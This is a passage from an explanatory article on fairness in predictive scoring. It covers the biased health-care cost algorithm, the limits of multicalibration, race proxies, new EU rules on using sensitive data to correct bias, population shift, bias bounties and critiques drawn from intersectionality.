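*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents such a case in American health care. Health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the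 97th percentile for enrolment. At that threshold, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

This happened because the algorithm predicted spending rather than illness. Black patients in the study had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20 on average), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care. They calculate that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

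Multicalibration would not have found this error, and it could have made it worse. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but the hospital spends heavily on 40% of one group and 20% of the other. A crude model that gives everybody a score of 0.3 treats the groups alike. An auditor that checks scores against spending will find both groups' scores wrong and change them to 0.4 and 0.2, which ranks the second group below the first.

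The remedy is to predict a different outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses the same case and credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that predicting a more direct measure of medical need improves both accuracy and equity. This was possible because the hospital also had diagnoses and laboratory results. A court has no comparable record of crimes that the police never detected, so the remedy is much harder to apply there.

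### Good scores, unfair decisions

Multicalibration does not limit how people use the scores. A bank can require a score of 0.6 from applicants in one neighbourhood and 0.8 from those in another. A hospital can offer a nurse to someone with a high risk score, and an insurer can refuse to cover that person because of the same score.

Ranking people by risk can also be the wrong rule. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. But a risk forecast doesn't measure how much the care would help. Suppose a programme would cut one patient's risk of an emergency admission from 0.80 to 0.78, and another's from 0.50 to 0.20. If a hospital has one place and ranks patients by risk, it will give the place to the first patient, who would benefit less, however well calibrated the scores are.

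Calibrated scores make some unfair choices easier to expose. If a score of 0.7 means the same thing in both neighbourhoods, the bank cannot defend a stricter threshold in one by claiming that the scores overrate applicants there. But an outside auditor can make this argument only if the bank reveals its thresholds as well as its scores.

### When nobody recorded race or sex

Many companies choose not to ask their customers about race, so nobody can directly check the results by race. The standard practice in finance is to guess each customer's race, and this guess is called a proxy. A popular method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, predicts a person's race from their surname and where they live.

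In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) work out what a proxy for group membership must get right so that a model that looks fair according to the proxy is actually fair. Guessing correctly for as many individuals as possible is the wrong goal. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 applicants each, a minority makes up 40% of the first and 10% of the second, and nothing else in the data hints at who belongs to it. The most accurate yes/no guess is that nobody does, which is right for 75% of applicants but useless for checking fairness.

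A proxy that gives everyone in the first neighbourhood 0.4 and everyone in the second 0.1 does better. Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of people in the first neighbourhood and 10% in the second, whichever group they belong to. The minority's error rate is then (400 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.1)/500 = 26%, and weighting each applicant by the proxy gives the same figure.

The proxy fails if error rates within a neighbourhood depend on whether a person belongs to the minority. Suppose the model is wrong about 45% of the minority in the first neighbourhood and 20% of everyone else there. The neighbourhood's overall error rate is still 30%, so the proxy still gives 26%, but the minority's true error rate is now 38%.

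Diana and colleagues therefore require the proxy itself to be multiaccurate. When the proxy has the right overall average, its average among the people a given model gets wrong must match the minority's true share of those people. The proxy in the last example fails this condition because it averages only 0.325 among the 400 people the model gets wrong, while 190 of them (47.5%) belong to the minority. The condition has to hold for every model that somebody might later train with the proxy. An organisation that has data on race can learn such a proxy through another game between a learner and an auditor, then share it with others. If the proxy's estimates of group error rates are within α of the truth, using it loosens the fairness constraint by at most 2α.

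A bank may have to accept whatever proxies it can get. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show how to limit the possible damage when the bank knows only each proxy's error rate. Let g be the true group, ĝ the proxy group, e the share of the population that the proxy puts on the wrong side, and M the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes. In the undivided form,

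error on g ≤ error on ĝ + min(e, √(M·e)).

Replacing ĝ with g changes the average residual by E[(g − ĝ)(f − y)]. The first factor is nonzero only for the misclassified share e, and no residual is larger than 1, so the change is at most e. The other limit, √(M·e), comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors. This limit is smaller than e when the model predicts outcomes better than the proxy predicts membership. For example, it is 0.04 when e = 0.08 and M = 0.02. The same bound holds for the multicalibration error.

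The bank can tighten the bound by multicalibrating its model on the proxy groups, as long as its squared error does not rise. Bharti and colleagues tried this on decision trees, hiding attributes that they actually knew. The worst-case multicalibration errors were:

| Prediction | Hidden attribute | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, California | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
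| Public health insurance, California | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

On the X-rays, the bounds were already 0.11 for a logistic regression and 0.12 for a neural network, and further corrections made almost no difference.

These bounds can warn of a problem, but they guarantee little for small groups because they average error over the whole population. A bound of 0.13 allows completely wrong scores for a group that makes up 13% of the population. A proxy's error rate can also look low just because the group is small. On the income data, the proxy for black women misclassified 2.7% of people. But if a group makes up 3% of a population, a proxy that puts nobody in the group misclassifies only 3%. The formula then limits the group's error to 0.03, which is already the maximum for a group of that size.

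European Union law now allows more organisations to use people's real attributes to detect and correct bias. Under the AI Act of 2024, only providers of high-risk AI systems could process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data-protection bodies had urged in January, according to the National Law Review. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task, so a bank would presumably have to explain why proxies are not enough. The bank must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The extended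 permission does not require organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but only from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When the population changes

A guarantee covers the population from which the audit data came. Suppose the bank opens branches in a new region. Let w(x) be the ratio of how common people with features x are in the new region to how common they are in the old one. If people with the same features repay at the same rate in both places, then

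E_new[f(x) − y] = E_old[w(x)(f(x) − y)].

The right-hand side is a multiaccuracy error with w in place of a group. The average score will therefore be right in the new region if w is close to a weighted sum of functions in C and the weights are not too large.

For example, suppose 20% of applicants in the old region and 50% in the new one are under 30, and the regions don't otherwise differ. Then w is 2.5 for applicants under 30 and 0.625 for everyone else. If C contains both age groups and the error on each is at most α, the average prediction in the new region is off by at most 3.125α. Multicalibration carries over in the same way at each score. Protecting a particular group in the new region also requires C to contain functions that combine w with membership of that group.

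A rich class of groups protects the bank against many possible changes at once, so the bank doesn't have to know in advance where it will expand. This protection may be one reason the corrected medical models of Kapash and colleagues still did better on patients from another place and time.

The protection covers only the groups in C. In the first section's table, a constant score of 0.5 was right on average for A and for B but wrong for applicants in both. Suppose that in one region 40% of applicants have both attributes, 40% have neither, 10% have only A and 10% have only B. Half of them still have A and half have B, but only 38% repay, while the score predicts 50%.

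No choice of groups will help if people with the same features start to behave differently, as borrowers may in a recession, or if the new region has kinds of people that the old data did not include. In either case, the bank has to collect new outcomes and audit again.

### Experts, algorithms or the public?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers wrote the list of groups themselves. A written list is easy to inspect, and a regulator can insist on adding a group to it, but it protects only the people that whoever wrote it thought of.

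Methods such as MCGrad avoid this limit by searching combinations of features, though somebody still has to choose the features. A search can also help people see what is wrong with a model. Kim and colleagues looked at which PPB photographs their auditor ranked as most in need of correction. In the first round, the top three were all of women, both black and white, while the photographs at the other end of the ranking were all of men in suits. In the second round, after one correction, the top photographs were all of dark-skinned women. A person had to look at the pictures to recognise each group.

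Bias bounties, like the contestable models in the sixth section, let anybody propose a group, but the participant also supplies a better model for it. The idea comes from software companies, which pay outsiders to find security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth proposed a procedure in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), which would work roughly like this for a bank:

1. The bank lets participants study its model and some data, but keeps a separate sample secret.
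2. A participant submits a rule that defines a group, and a model that is meant to make fewer mistakes on that group. The model can be as simple as "approve everyone".
3. The bank uses the secret sample to multiply the group's share of the population by the fall in its error rate. If the result reaches a fixed threshold, the bank accepts the submission.
4. From then on, the new model scores members of the group and the old one scores everybody else.
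5. If this makes things worse for a group from an earlier submission, the bank sends that group's members back to the version that served them better.

With a threshold of 0.01, a submission passes if it lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Each accepted submission lowers the overall error rate by at least one percentage point, so a model that starts with an error rate of 20% can be improved in this way at most 20 times.

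This limit also protects against overfitting to the secret sample, the danger of repeated checks described in the third section. The sample must be large enough for the bank to test every submission that any sequence of answers could lead to. With 1,000 submissions and no limit on acceptances, there are about 10^301 possible submissions. If the bank can accept at most 20, there are about 10^43 (leaving aside the repairs in step 5). The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible submissions, so the limit cuts the data required to about a seventh. With the limit in place, allowing 10,000 submissions instead of 1,000 would take only about 50% more data.

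A bounty is the most open of these arrangements, but it favours people with the skill and time to take part. It also does little for small groups, because at the same threshold a group with a 1% share would qualify only if its error rate fell from 100% to zero. In the European Union, a bank that relied on Article 4a could not give participants its data on ethnic origin. The bank would also still decide which features to record, which outcome to predict and where to set the threshold.

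### Is a group more than a combination of attributes?

Some critics think a better search would not solve the problem. Gohar and Cheng report a 2022 argument by Kong that definitions of intersectional fairness arbitrarily limit the subgroups to those a method can find efficiently, which is itself a form of the gerrymandering the definitions are meant to stop. This criticism is fair when a bank has set γ or chosen C for its own convenience, but it is a weak argument for going back to two or three broad groups, which would leave out far more people.

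The more serious objection concerns what intersectionality means. Crenshaw's theory is about how discrimination works, and one of her main examples was a lawsuit black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no black women before 1964. When it later laid off workers by seniority, all the black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court refused to let the women combine their claims of race and sex discrimination.

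A model that predicted which workers had enough seniority to survive the layoffs could have been perfectly calibrated for black women. Adding them to C would then have changed nothing, because the predictions about them would already have been correct. The injustice lay in the earlier refusal to hire them and in a layoff rule that built on that refusal.

Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao take up a related criticism in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024). Demographic features only approximate the more complex conditions that shape people's shared experience, so equal performance across rigid categories need not be fair. They therefore derive the groups from the data, as overlapping clusters of similar people. Someone might belong to one cluster with 70% probability and to another with 30%. An error in that person's score is then weighted by 0.7 in the first cluster's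 total and by 0.3 in the second's.

Their algorithm calibrates the scores for all plausible ways of clustering the population at once, so it does not have to find the right clusters first. After T people, its average error is about 1/√T, compared with 1/T^(1/3) for a method that finds the clusters and then makes predictions. For 10,000 people, that is 0.01 instead of 0.05, ignoring constants.

Dai and colleagues do not claim to have fully answered the critics. Their clusters still come from recorded features, and their model assumes that a person's cluster adds no information about the outcome beyond what is in the features. Their method therefore also can't account for a history of exclusion that left no trace in those features. Gohar and Cheng want a wider range of stakeholders to help design the definitions. These stakeholders could help most while the bank is still deciding what to record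 and what to predict.
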